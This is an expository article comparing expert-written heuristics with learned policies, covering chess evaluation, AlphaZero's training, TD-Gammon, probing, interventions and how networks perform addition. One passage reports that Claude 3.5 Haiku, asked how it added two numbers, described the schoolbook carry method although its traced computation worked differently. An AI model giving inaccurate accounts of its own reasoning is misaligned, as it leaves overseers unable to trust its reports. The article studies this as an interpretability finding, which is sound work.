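# Learned and expert-written heuristics: when learning systems arrive at human rules and when they surpass them

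## Expert rules, learned policies and how each is made

A heuristic is a rule that picks or ranks options without working out every consequence. Chess players have many, such as "put your rooks on open files" (columns of the board with no pawns on them). A player who follows this advice usually gets a decent move without calculating the rest of the game. Experts in planning, scheduling and engineering design have similar rules, and for decades programmers have copied them into software. Other programs start without the experts' rules and learn their own from practice. Board games are a good place to compare expert and learned rules because the rules of play are exact, every game has a clear result, and a large literature records what experts believe.

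Chess players, human or machine, need heuristics because there are too many possible games to check. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves and that a 40-move game can go about 10¹²⁰ ways. A machine that checked one of these every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

### Policies, values and search

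A policy maps each situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Shannon called it a "strategy", and his simplest example is to pick a legal move at random. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a chess game, so this policy gives each a probability of 1/20. Shannon played a few games against this terrible policy and generally checkmated it in four or five moves.

A value function estimates how well things will turn out from a given situation. In chess, if a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, a value of 0.3 for White means that White's expected result is somewhat better than a draw. A player can turn a value function into a policy by scoring the position each legal move leads to and playing the move with the highest score.

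Search means looking ahead through moves and replies before choosing a move. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so White's moves score +1, −7 and −6, and White plays the first. This procedure is called minimax. Search also protects against errors in rough scores. Just after White captures a queen, a count of the pieces puts White a queen ahead, even if Black is about to take a queen back. Shannon proposed looking ahead until the position is quiet, with no exchange in progress, and only then scoring it.

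The two main ways to learn a policy or a value function are imitation learning and self-play. Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce experts' recorded choices. For example, a programmer feeds it positions from grandmaster games and adjusts it until it gives a high probability to the move the grandmaster played. In self-play, a system learns from games against copies of itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) recounts how Beal and Smith used self-play to learn the values of the chess pieces. Their program started from random values and used no expert games.

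To tell whether any of this produces a better player, researchers mostly use Elo, a rating scale on which a difference in points predicts the expected score between two players, with a draw counting as half a win. In the usual version a player who is *d* points ahead expects a score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game. A chess player rated 200 points above an opponent should therefore take about 76 points from 100 games. (Silver and colleagues print the formula with *e* in place of 10. Taken literally, that would turn the 76 into 62.)

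### Scoring a chess position by hand

Shannon's own value function is a weighted sum. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Every doubled, backward or isolated pawn, all of them hard to defend, costs half a point. Every legal move a side has available adds 0.1, which is a crude measure of mobility. The score is White's total minus Black's. In general form,

score = *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + *w*₃*φ*₃ + …

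where each *φ* is a feature, meaning a number that a program can read off the board, and each *w* is the weight a person has given it. Shannon called the 0.5 and the 0.1 rough estimates. He also listed an exposed king as a weakness but put no figure on it. For the sake of an example, let each pawn on the three squares in front of its own king be worth 0.3.

In one example position, White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on a2, b2 and c2, and Black has a king on g8, a knight on c6 and pawns on e7, f7, g7 and h7. Neither side can capture anything, and no pawn is doubled, backward or isolated.

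| Feature | White | Black | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 8 | 7 | +1 | 1 | +1.0 |
| Mobility (legal moves) | 23 | 17 | +6 | 0.1 | +0.6 |
| King safety (pawns in front of the king) | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| Score | | | | | +0.7 |

White comes out ahead by a little less than a pawn, but the result depends heavily on the weights. Raising the king-safety weight from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the score to −0.2, so the same position favours Black.

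Strong programs kept this design for a long time. Stockfish, which won the 2016 computer chess championship, used it until its developers switched to a neural network. Silver and colleagues describe its evaluation as a weighted sum of hand-made features, with weights tuned partly by hand and partly automatically. Cafiero (2026), in *Chess*, reproduces the middle-game code, which has ten terms, including material, mobility, threats and the king, followed by an adjustment for how winnable the position is. Material usually dominates. The tutorial *Chess Programming Part VI* reports that the creators of Chess 4.5, an older program, estimated that even an enormous advantage in position, mobility and safety was worth less than a pawn and a half.

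Whoever writes such a function has to choose the features, decide how to combine them (the simplest way is to add them up) and set the weights. A learning system can do some or all of this work.

### How AlphaZero trains

Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, the rules of chess, a network whose layout matches the board's grid, and a few minor facts such as the typical number of legal moves. It learned the rest without piece values, an opening book or human games.

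Its central component is a neural network, a formula with a great many adjustable numbers. The network takes a position and produces a policy, **p**, which gives a probability to every move, and a value, *v*, which estimates the final result on the scale from −1 to +1. Training begins with the adjustable numbers set at random, so at first both outputs are arbitrary.

Before each move, the program runs a tree search guided by the network. In training, each search consists of 800 simulations. A simulation starts from the current position and follows one path through the tree of possible continuations. At every step it favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good values so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. The network's value for the position at the end of the path is then included in the running average for every move on that path. After the last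 simulation, the program counts how often each move from the current position was tried and converts these counts into probabilities, which are the search result, **π**.

**π** is normally a better policy than **p** because it takes into account what happens next. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.6 to a tempting capture and 0.1 to a quiet retreat. Simulations of the capture repeatedly reach a strong reply, so the capture's average value falls and later simulations turn to other moves. The final count might be 120 visits for the capture and 600 for the retreat, so that **π** gives them 0.15 and 0.75. This search averages the values of the positions it explores below a move, whereas minimax uses the score of only one. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network because the network's errors tend to cancel out, whereas minimax carries the largest errors up to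 the root of the search tree.

AlphaZero then plays whole games against itself, picking moves in proportion to the visit counts, with some random noise so that it also tries moves it currently rates as poor. When a game ends, the rules determine the result *z*, which is +1, 0 or −1. Every position from the game then has two targets, the search result **π** and the outcome *z*.

The last step is to adjust the network so that its outputs move closer to those targets. The quantity to reduce is

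*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first part is the squared error of the value. If the network valued a position at 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, this part is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The middle part is large when the network gives a low probability to moves that the search weighted heavily. In the example above, the retreat contributes −0.75 × ln 0.1, or about 1.73, which would drop to 0.22 if the network raised the move's probability to 0.75. The final part penalizes extreme values of the adjustable numbers *θ*.

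The adjusted network is used immediately in the next games. It can now produce in a single pass roughly what previously took 800 simulations, so the next search starts from a better estimate and finds better moves, which become the new training targets. In chess, this loop ran for 700,000 training steps and 44 million games, which took nine hours on several thousand of Google's specialised chips. The training formula does not include expert opinion, so if AlphaZero agrees with chess books, it is not because it was trained to.

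### Samuel, Deep Blue and TD-Gammon

The idea of using search to correct a program's own scores is much older than AlphaZero. Samuel described it in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). His program, running on an IBM 704, scored checkers positions with a weighted sum like Shannon's. It learned the weights for 38 features chosen by people, using 16 at a time. After each move, it compared its score for the position one move earlier with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the earlier score was too low, the program gave more weight to the features that had raised it. In self-play, one copy, Alpha, adjusted its weights this way while another, Beta, kept its weights fixed throughout the game. Beta took over Alpha's weights when Alpha did better. Samuel set only one term by hand, the advantage in pieces, and excluded it from the learning because it defined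 the program's goal.

Within 28 games Samuel's checkers program had become "a better-than-average player", though it never learned to play conventionally and its openings tended to be weak. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) reported that learning was quick at first and then hit a plateau, which it attributed to the "man-generated" list of features. Samuel was by his own account not a very good checkers player, and the masters he consulted mostly could not put what they knew into words.

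The same paper contains an early measurement of how closely a learned heuristic follows expert choices as training goes on. Samuel took positions from master games and counted how many of the alternative moves the program scored below the master's move (*L*) and how many it scored as high or higher (*H*). The measure (*L* − *H*)/(*L* + *H*) runs from −1 to +1. For the weighted sum, it levelled off at 0.26 after about 50,000 moves. A newer method, which looked up combinations of features in tables instead of adding the features, reached 0.48 after about 175,000. This means the weighted sum placed about 63% of the alternatives below the master's move and the tables about 74%. Because both methods learned by imitation, the rise mostly shows how well each could absorb the masters' play. It doesn't show whether a program learning on its own would have come to prefer the same moves.

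IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov over six games in 1997, evaluated positions with features that grandmasters had helped to design. It is hard to say how much those features contributed to the win. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) list the complex evaluation function as one of several factors, along with a purpose-built search chip, massive parallelism and a strong emphasis on searching critical lines more deeply.

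By then a backgammon program had changed some experts' minds. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that started from random weights and learned a value function from self-play. It used temporal difference learning, which shifts each prediction towards the one made a move later, and the last prediction towards the actual result. After 200,000 games of self-play, the best network given only the raw board as input matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program. Neurogammon had learned by imitating expert games and also used hand-made features. When Tesauro added those features to the self-taught network, it far surpassed Neurogammon. The version that made TD-Gammon famous included these features, so it used some human knowledge.

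TD-Gammon's best-known departure from expert play concerned the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. For some 30 years nearly all experts had "slotted", moving one checker from the 6 point to the 5 point and accepting a high risk of losing ground for the chance of a strong blocking position. TD-Gammon rated splitting the two rearmost checkers higher. In 1992 the former world champion Bill Robertie published an analysis in which the program had played out both choices to the end many times with different dice, and splitting did better. This test was not fully independent, because TD-Gammon chose the moves in the playouts. Tesauro argues that such playouts have proved reliable even with weaker programs. More independent evidence came from a few top players who tried splitting and had some notable tournament successes. By 1995 slotting had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

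For years nobody managed to repeat this in other games. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, in *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences* (2000), wrote of "lingering disappointment" over attempts in chess, Go and Othello. They noted that backgammon is unusually well suited to the method because games are quick to play and a small change in the position usually makes only a small change in its value. AlphaZero eventually succeeded in chess, without the hand-made features. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, reported that it had found common human openings and ideas about king safety and pawn structure on its own, but seemed to give material less weight than human players do.

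Such a mixture is hard to interpret. Samuel's checkers program and TD-Gammon both departed from convention in the opening, but Samuel's program played weakly there, while backgammon experts came to accept TD-Gammon's choices. Agreement is also hard to interpret, because a program may match the experts either because they are right or because it works with the features they chose. This raises two questions. Does a learning system arrive at the experts' rules without being taught them? And what can we infer from the answer about whether it can do better than the experts?

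## Three ways a learned heuristic can resemble a human rule

When Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero had found ideas about king safety on its own, they could have meant three things. AlphaZero might choose the moves that a player who worries about the king would choose. Its network might contain a number that goes up when the king is safer. Or AlphaZero might follow the same steps as Shannon's weighted sum.

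Behavioural resemblance means the learned policy and the expert rule choose the same actions. Representational resemblance means researchers can read the quantities in the expert rule from the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. Algorithmic resemblance means the network reaches its answer by the same steps as the expert rule. These claims need different tests because a network can choose the same actions as the expert rule without encoding the expert's concepts, or encode those concepts without following the expert's steps.

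### Counting agreements

The simplest measure of similarity in behaviour is the agreement rate, the share of situations in which both choosers pick the same action. Obvious choices can inflate it. Suppose a learned chess policy and an expert rule agree on 170 of 200 positions, or 85%. If 140 of the 200 positions have one obvious move, such as taking back a queen, and both choosers always find it, then they agree on only 30 of the other 60, or 50%. Agreement is informative in those 60 contested cases because competent choosers differ on them.

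Even the 50% agreement may overstate how much judgement is shared. If each contested position has two serious candidate moves, two players who choose between them at random will agree half the time. In that case, the 85% is compatible with no shared judgement about the hard positions. With only 60 cases, the margin of error is also wide, about 13 percentage points either way.

It is better to have a separate panel of strong players or programs identify the contested cases, keeping the positions on which the panel splits. If a case counted as contested only when the learned heuristic and the human rule differed, their agreement on contested cases would be zero by definition. The source of the positions also matters, since a self-taught program may steer its games into positions that people rarely reach.

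An agreement rate looks only at each chooser's top choice. If both choosers give probabilities to all the available actions, a common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *p*(*a*) ln [*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)],

where *p*(*a*) is the probability that the experts choose action *a*, *q*(*a*) is the probability from the learned policy, and the sum runs over all actions. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Say that experts split 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 between three moves. A policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.02, while one with 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has a divergence of 0.36. Both have the same favourite move as the experts, so the agreement rate treats them alike, but the second policy has nearly ruled out a move that experts choose 30% of the time. The measure is not symmetric, so anyone who reports it has to say which distribution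 is *p*.

### A robot that pushes objects

Continuous actions almost never match exactly, so Kiatos, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Reinforcement Learning Pushing Policies via Heuristic Rules*, measured angles. In their simulation, a robotic finger pushes a target object out of clutter until it is more than 3 cm from the nearest obstacle, which leaves room for a gripper.

Two hand-written rules for the task both push the target towards empty space. The global rule scores every point in the workspace by its distance to the nearest obstacle or edge, then aims for whichever of the best-scoring points is nearest to the target. The local rule does the same within an area around the target a quarter of the size of the workspace. The learned policy was trained without either rule. Its reward was +1 for clearing the target and −1 for pushing it out of the workspace, with a small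 penalty for each push.

For each push, they compared the learned policy's angle *θ*ₚ with the angle *θ*ₕ that a hand-written rule would have chosen in the same scene:

*e* = ½(1 − cos|*θ*ₕ − *θ*ₚ|)

The error is 0 if the directions are the same, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite. For comparison, Kiatos and colleagues trained two more policies, each with a reward that penalised departures from one of the two rules. Over 200 episodes per policy, the ordinary learned policy's errors against the local rule were distributed much like those of the policy trained to follow that rule. Against the global rule, the ordinary policy had fewer small errors than the policy trained to follow it. They concluded that the ordinary policy had learned something closer to the local rule than to the global one.

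This evidence is fairly weak because it rests on the shapes of distributions, with no average angle, and the reported difference lies in errors between 0 and 0.2, a range that includes any two pushes up to 53 degrees apart. The difference does have a plausible explanation. Training gave less weight to rewards further in the future, and each push could only go a short distance, so the target's immediate surroundings mattered most.

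The learned policy also performed worse than the rule it resembled. It cleared the target in 89.1% of scenes, against 97.9% for the global rule and 98.8% for the local one. Rewarding the learner for following the global rule raised its success to 94.8%, while rewarding it for following the local rule raised it to 92.3%. Kiatos and colleagues take the smaller gain as a further sign that the policy already resembled the local rule. That could be right, but the local rule would also produce a smaller gain if the global rule were a better training signal.

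None of this shows whether the network computes anything like a map of empty space. A policy that looks only one or two pushes ahead might favour nearby gaps without such a map. At the extreme, a table listing an expert's move for every chess position would match the expert's play exactly without containing any concept of king safety.

### Reading concepts from activations

To look for concepts inside a network, researchers often use a linear probe, a simple weighted sum fitted to the network's activations to test whether they encode a given concept. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the tool. In its plainest form it is

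estimate = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + *w*₃*h*₃ + … + *b*,

where each *h* is one activation and the researcher fits the weights *w* and the constant *b*. This is the same kind of formula as Shannon's evaluation, with activations in place of features.

King safety can be measured crudely by the number of pawns in front of the king. A researcher might collect 10,000 chess positions, count those pawns in each, and run the positions through the network while recording one layer's activations. The researcher then fits a weighted sum of the activations to the counts in 8,000 positions, without changing the network, and tests how well it predicts the counts in the other 2,000. If the predictions are good, a simple sum can recover the count from that layer.

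However, a probe can predict a concept accurately even if the network hasn't learned it. A material count is a weighted sum of the pieces on the board, so a probe fitted to the raw input would recover it perfectly without the network. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares probes of the network's layers with probes of its input.

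Another risk is that the probe learns the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the activations of the language model ELMo. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo had no way to learn these tags, so a probe could only get them right by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe that was itself a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the neural one, so the neural probe's high score is much weaker evidence about what ELMo had learned.

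Selectivity can also complicate comparisons between layers. ELMo's first layer beat its second by 0.6 points on the real tags, but its selectivity was 5.4 points lower, so it is unclear which layer represents parts of speech better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internals, still presents this control as a way to tell whether a probe has found the concept or just fitted something irrelevant. The result is sometimes very clear, as in *Refit the Probe* (2026), where probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) scored at least 99.97% on the real labels and about 50% on shuffled ones.

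Researchers can also run the same test on an untrained network, which has the same layout but random weights. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) scored the similarity of two networks' activations on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs of trained language models averaged 0.612, but pairs of untrained ones averaged 0.864. This suggests that much of the resemblance between networks can come from their design.

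These controls leave a gap in comparisons between machines and experts. A researcher has to choose the concept before fitting the probe, as Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*. Probing for a list of human concepts can therefore find only those concepts, and cannot show how much of the network's knowledge is missing from the list.

### Does the network use the concept?

The main limit of probes is that they can detect a concept the network doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrates this with artificial data containing a property that was random noise, unrelated to the network's task. The network encoded the property anyway, and a probe could read it at well above chance. A chess network might likewise encode the number of pawns around its king without using it to choose moves.

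To test whether a network uses a concept, researchers change its activations and watch the output. They might delete the direction that a probe has found, which is called ablation, or push the activations further along it, which is called steering. In activation patching, they record activations while the network processes one input and copy them in while it processes another. If a chess network uses its king-safety number, raising that number should make it rate the position more highly. The change should also leave unrelated judgements alone, since scrambling almost any network will change how it plays.

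Usama and Chang trained a probe on one language model's activations to predict whether its answer to a reasoning problem would be correct. The probe was right 66% of the time when applied to other models. They then deleted the information the probe used, which changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers, depending on the procedure. They concluded that the models share this information without using it. But always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 62.9%, so there was little information to delete.

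Another weakness of deletion is that removing a single direction may leave the same information along other directions, where a newly fitted probe could still pick it up. *Refit the Probe* argues that removing one direction therefore does not test whether a network needs the concept.

Addition allows a stricter test, because the method taught in schools has an exact intermediate quantity, the carry. To add 36 and 59, a pupil adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5 and carries the 1 into the next column. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found that linear probes could read carries from the activations of Olmo-3, an open language model. Dalton then flipped a carry from 0 to 1, or the reverse, in problems where this should change exactly one digit of the answer. In a column containing 2 and 4, for example, changing the incoming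 carry from 0 to 1 should change the digit from 6 to 7.

Steering along the probe's direction did not work, and direct patching never produced the right answer. A more elaborate method, which learns what part of the activations to swap, did so in 1 of 64 pairs of problems for an early version of the model and 8 of 64 for the final one. Olmo-3 might still use carries but spread them over many places or store them in a form that these methods cannot handle, and Dalton does not conclude that it ignores them. A successful intervention is good evidence that a network uses a concept, but an intervention can fail just because the researcher changed the wrong thing.

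### Adding on a circle

Intervening on one quantity still doesn't reveal the whole procedure. The clearest examples of working out a whole procedure come from modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. A person working modulo 113 would add 70 and 60 to get 130, then subtract 113 to get 17.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, does it quite differently. They trained the network on 30% of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, and it eventually got nearly all the other pairs right. It places each number at an angle on a circle and combines the angles with trigonometric identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. The score for each candidate answer *c* is then roughly a weighted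 sum of terms like

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

with one term for each of five values of *k*.

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. The network needs several terms because one cannot clearly separate the correct answer from the wrong ones, and only the correct answer scores high on all five. With *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full lap. With *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99.

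Nanda and colleagues supported this account with interventions. Performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies and improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies. The network and a person with a pencil give the same answers to nearly every sum, so comparing their answers would never show that they work in different ways.

Two networks can also represent numbers in the same way but use different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two networks to add modulo 59, and both placed the numbers on circles. One added the angles, a method they call the Clock. The other had a simplified design, without the mechanism that lets a transformer multiply its inputs together. It found the midpoint between the two numbers' positions and used its direction to find the answer, a method they call the Pizza.

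The Pizza method works poorly when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre whatever their sum. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A network using this method should therefore have scores that favour its answer less strongly for such inputs, and Zhong and colleagues observed this. When they isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The network compensates for the weakness by using several circles. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

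McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe Clocks and Pizzas as versions of one general method rather than two separate algorithms. They relate this method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a group, and only one number belongs to both groups. According to the paper, networks with either type of circuit do something similar with approximate groups.

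Two programs can carry out the same search while storing their data differently, and whether they run the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. If the description is vague enough, every system that adds correctly uses the same algorithm, so a claim that a learned heuristic and a human rule share an algorithm has to state its level of detail.

### How language models add

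Small networks trained only on modular sums might be a special case. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three general language models add numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. All three models represent a number as a kind of helix, which combines a position along a line that increases with the number and positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The position on the circle of period 10 gives the last digit, which is reminiscent of how people write numbers.

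To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it a sum with one number changed, then patched in activations for the original number. Patching in the real activations raised the model's score for the original answer by 8.34. A reconstruction from the fitted helix, which uses nine numbers, raised it by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial fit of the same size. Layers 14 to 18 appear to build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

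Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one. They acknowledge that the Clock algorithm could be one of several methods working together. Nikankin and colleagues had argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics in particular neurons rather than a single algorithm.

Good number representations also don't guarantee a general procedure. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) reports that a Llama model's accuracy at addition still collapsed on longer numbers after its internal representations had improved. This is a harsh test, though, because the model has to both represent the longer numbers and add them, and it could fail at either.

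The most direct comparison with the schoolbook method comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread) traces how the model adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates that the sum is near 92. Another determines that the sum ends in 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The model combines these results to get 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5, and nothing in this account corresponds to carrying a 1.

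When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it gave the schoolbook explanation: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. They suggest that it learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, but learned to add by a separate process that it cannot report on. Asking a system how it works is therefore a poor test of algorithmic resemblance.

Like a pupil using the schoolbook method, the model has memorised the table of one-digit sums, and an intervention confirms that it uses the table. In one example, the model had to complete the year of a journal citation, which required adding 36 to a number ending in 9. Replacing the internal feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The model therefore handles last digits as the schoolbook method does but handles the carry differently, so it would be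 incomplete to call the two methods simply "the same" or "different".

The table sets out how much each kind of test can support.

| Test | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate on all cases | The two choosers usually act alike on these cases | That they agree on anything difficult |
| Agreement on contested cases | They make similar choices where competent choosers differ, if the rate is above chance | Why they agree |
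| Divergence between action distributions | How similar their preferences are across all actions | Why the preferences are similar |
| Linear probe with controls | Activations encode the concept, beyond what the input, the layout or the probe supplies | That the network uses the concept |
| Intervention on activations | Changing the encoded concept changes the output as predicted | The full procedure or, if it fails, that the concept goes unused |
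| Tracing the computation, with interventions | Which steps the network follows, at a stated level of detail | That it follows the same steps on other inputs, or that other networks do |

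## Tracking resemblance through training: AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero

Testing a finished network shows how closely it resembles an expert rule, but not how the resemblance developed. Researchers track this by repeating the tests on checkpoints, copies of the network saved at different points in training. If the resemblance grows from one checkpoint to the next, the network is converging on the expert rule.

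The two fullest studies of this kind came from separate teams at DeepMind. The first, in 2017, reported how AlphaGo Zero, a self-taught Go program, changed over three days of training. The second, in 2021, followed AlphaZero through its training in chess. The chess study is easier to learn from because it looked inside the network as well as at its moves.

### Probing AlphaZero at every checkpoint

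AlphaZero never saw a human game, so *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), a later study of a chess network, calls it an ideal independent test of whether networks develop human concepts.

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero for a million steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position, and took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation function. These include material, mobility, threats, king safety and the total score, most with separate versions for each side and each phase of the game. Stockfish's king safety score depends on much more than the number of pawns, including how many enemy pieces attack the squares around the king and what kind they are.

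They programmed another 116 concepts themselves. Some of these are simple facts, such as whether a player has two bishops. Others require looking ahead, such as whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move if it were their turn.

The test positions came from 100,000 randomly chosen human games. For a typical numerical concept, the team fitted a probe to 100,000 positions and tested it on another 30,000. They used the same positions at every checkpoint, so a change in the probe's accuracy had to come from a change in the network.

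Each of the network's 20 layers produces 16,384 activations, enough for an unrestricted probe to find accidental patterns. The team therefore used a sparse probe, which minimises

(1/*N*) Σ (*ĉ* − *c*)² + *λ* Σ |*w*|,

where *c* is the true value of the concept, *ĉ* is the probe's prediction, *N* is the number of positions and each *w* is a weight. (The full version also penalises the constant term.) The first part is the average squared error. The second part penalises large weights and drives most of them to zero, so the probe has to make do with a small share of the activations. The price is that a sparse probe may miss a concept that the network spreads thinly over thousands of activations.

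The score for each probe is

*r*² = 1 − Σ(*c* − *ĉ*)² / Σ(*c* − *c̄*)²,

where *c̄* is the concept's average value. Suppose that four positions have Stockfish scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the probe predicts 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 4. Its squared errors add up to 0.5. Someone who always answered with the average, 2.5, would have squared errors adding up to 5, so *r*² is 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.9. A perfect probe scores 1, and always giving the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts the team used equal numbers of both answers and rescaled the accuracy in the same spirit, so that a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

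They also fitted probes to the raw board and to random numbers, as controls. The scores for each concept form a grid, with network layers along one axis and training steps along the other. McGrath and colleagues call this a what-when-where plot because it shows what the network encodes, when in training the concept appears and where in the network.

### What the probes found

Most of the change happened early. At the start of training, the probes could hardly predict Stockfish's total score. Their accuracy began to climb after about 16,000 steps, passed an *r*² of 0.75 at the tenth layer by 64,000 steps, and levelled off at around 128,000, with seven-eighths of the training left. For many other concepts, accuracy started to rise at about 32,000 steps. The team repeated the analysis on a second training run and got very similar plots.

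An *r*² of 0.75 is high for a formula that AlphaZero was never given, but it leaves a quarter of the variation in Stockfish's score unexplained.

The plots also show that probes for threats to capture the queen became more accurate over the first several layers. This makes sense because each layer combines information only from neighbouring squares, so the network needs several layers to follow a bishop along a diagonal. Accuracy for the checkmate threat kept rising through the whole network, from which McGrath and colleagues infer that the network looks at least one move ahead even without the search. Similarly, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* cites a 2024 finding by Jenner and colleagues that Leela, an open chess program, learns a look-ahead computation.

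In well-trained networks, probe accuracy for Stockfish's measures of threats, material and imbalance (which compares the two sides' mix of pieces) peaked in an early layer and fell sharply in later ones. The network may use these quantities for an intermediate calculation and then discard them, or it may convert them into a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. Probing only the last layer would therefore have underestimated how much of Stockfish's evaluation AlphaZero encodes.

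The probes never did well on some other concepts, even at their best. One was the number of a player's own pawns on the same colour of square as the player's only bishop. These pawns obstruct the bishop, and Stockfish 8 subtracts points for them. On a few other concepts, the probes scored close to zero throughout training. Many of the failures involved pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the sparse probe is at fault, because most boards have more pawns than other pieces and a probe needs more weights to track them. The failures therefore don't show that AlphaZero makes no use of expert knowledge about pawns.

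### Where the probe and Stockfish disagree

The probe's mistakes can be informative too. The team examined the worst 0.05% of errors, about 15 positions, from the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 of the final network. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction was better for White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 Black's queen could be captured.

The two programs divide the work between evaluation and search differently. Stockfish follows an exchange of pieces to its end before it scores the position, much as Shannon proposed in 1950, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account. The two programs' assessments of these positions may well match once Stockfish has finished searching.

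The team examined this combination of concept, layer and checkpoint first, so they did not pick it for its neat result. But they expect it to be unusual, and think many other errors are failures of the probe.

### Fitting a human formula to AlphaZero's value

To connect the concepts to AlphaZero's judgement of positions, McGrath and colleagues turned the probing around. They took human concepts as the input and tried to predict the network's value, *v*, with the formula

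*v̂* = tanh(*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *b*).

The expression in brackets is a weighted sum like Shannon's. The tanh function maps this sum to the range from −1 to +1, where AlphaZero's values lie. The team fitted new weights for every checkpoint, so the weights show how the best human-style summary of AlphaZero's judgement changed during training.

The first version used only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. By about 128,000 steps, the fitted weights had moved close to the standard piece values that beginners learn. This is striking because nobody had told AlphaZero that a rook is worth more than a bishop. However, the team minimised absolute errors instead of squared errors because squared errors "systematically underestimated piece weights". If they judged this underestimation against the standard values, this choice may have produced part of the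 agreement, which slightly weakens the result.

The second version used six of Stockfish's broader concepts. Material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility began to matter from 32,000 steps, around the time that the probes began to detect many of them in the network. Space, which counts safe squares for knights and bishops on the four central files in a player's own half of the board, came late and had a fairly low weight. Imbalance contributed almost nothing.

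Human beginners also learn about material first, so AlphaZero's order of learning looks similar to theirs. But the formula only summarises AlphaZero's outputs and doesn't show how the network computes them.

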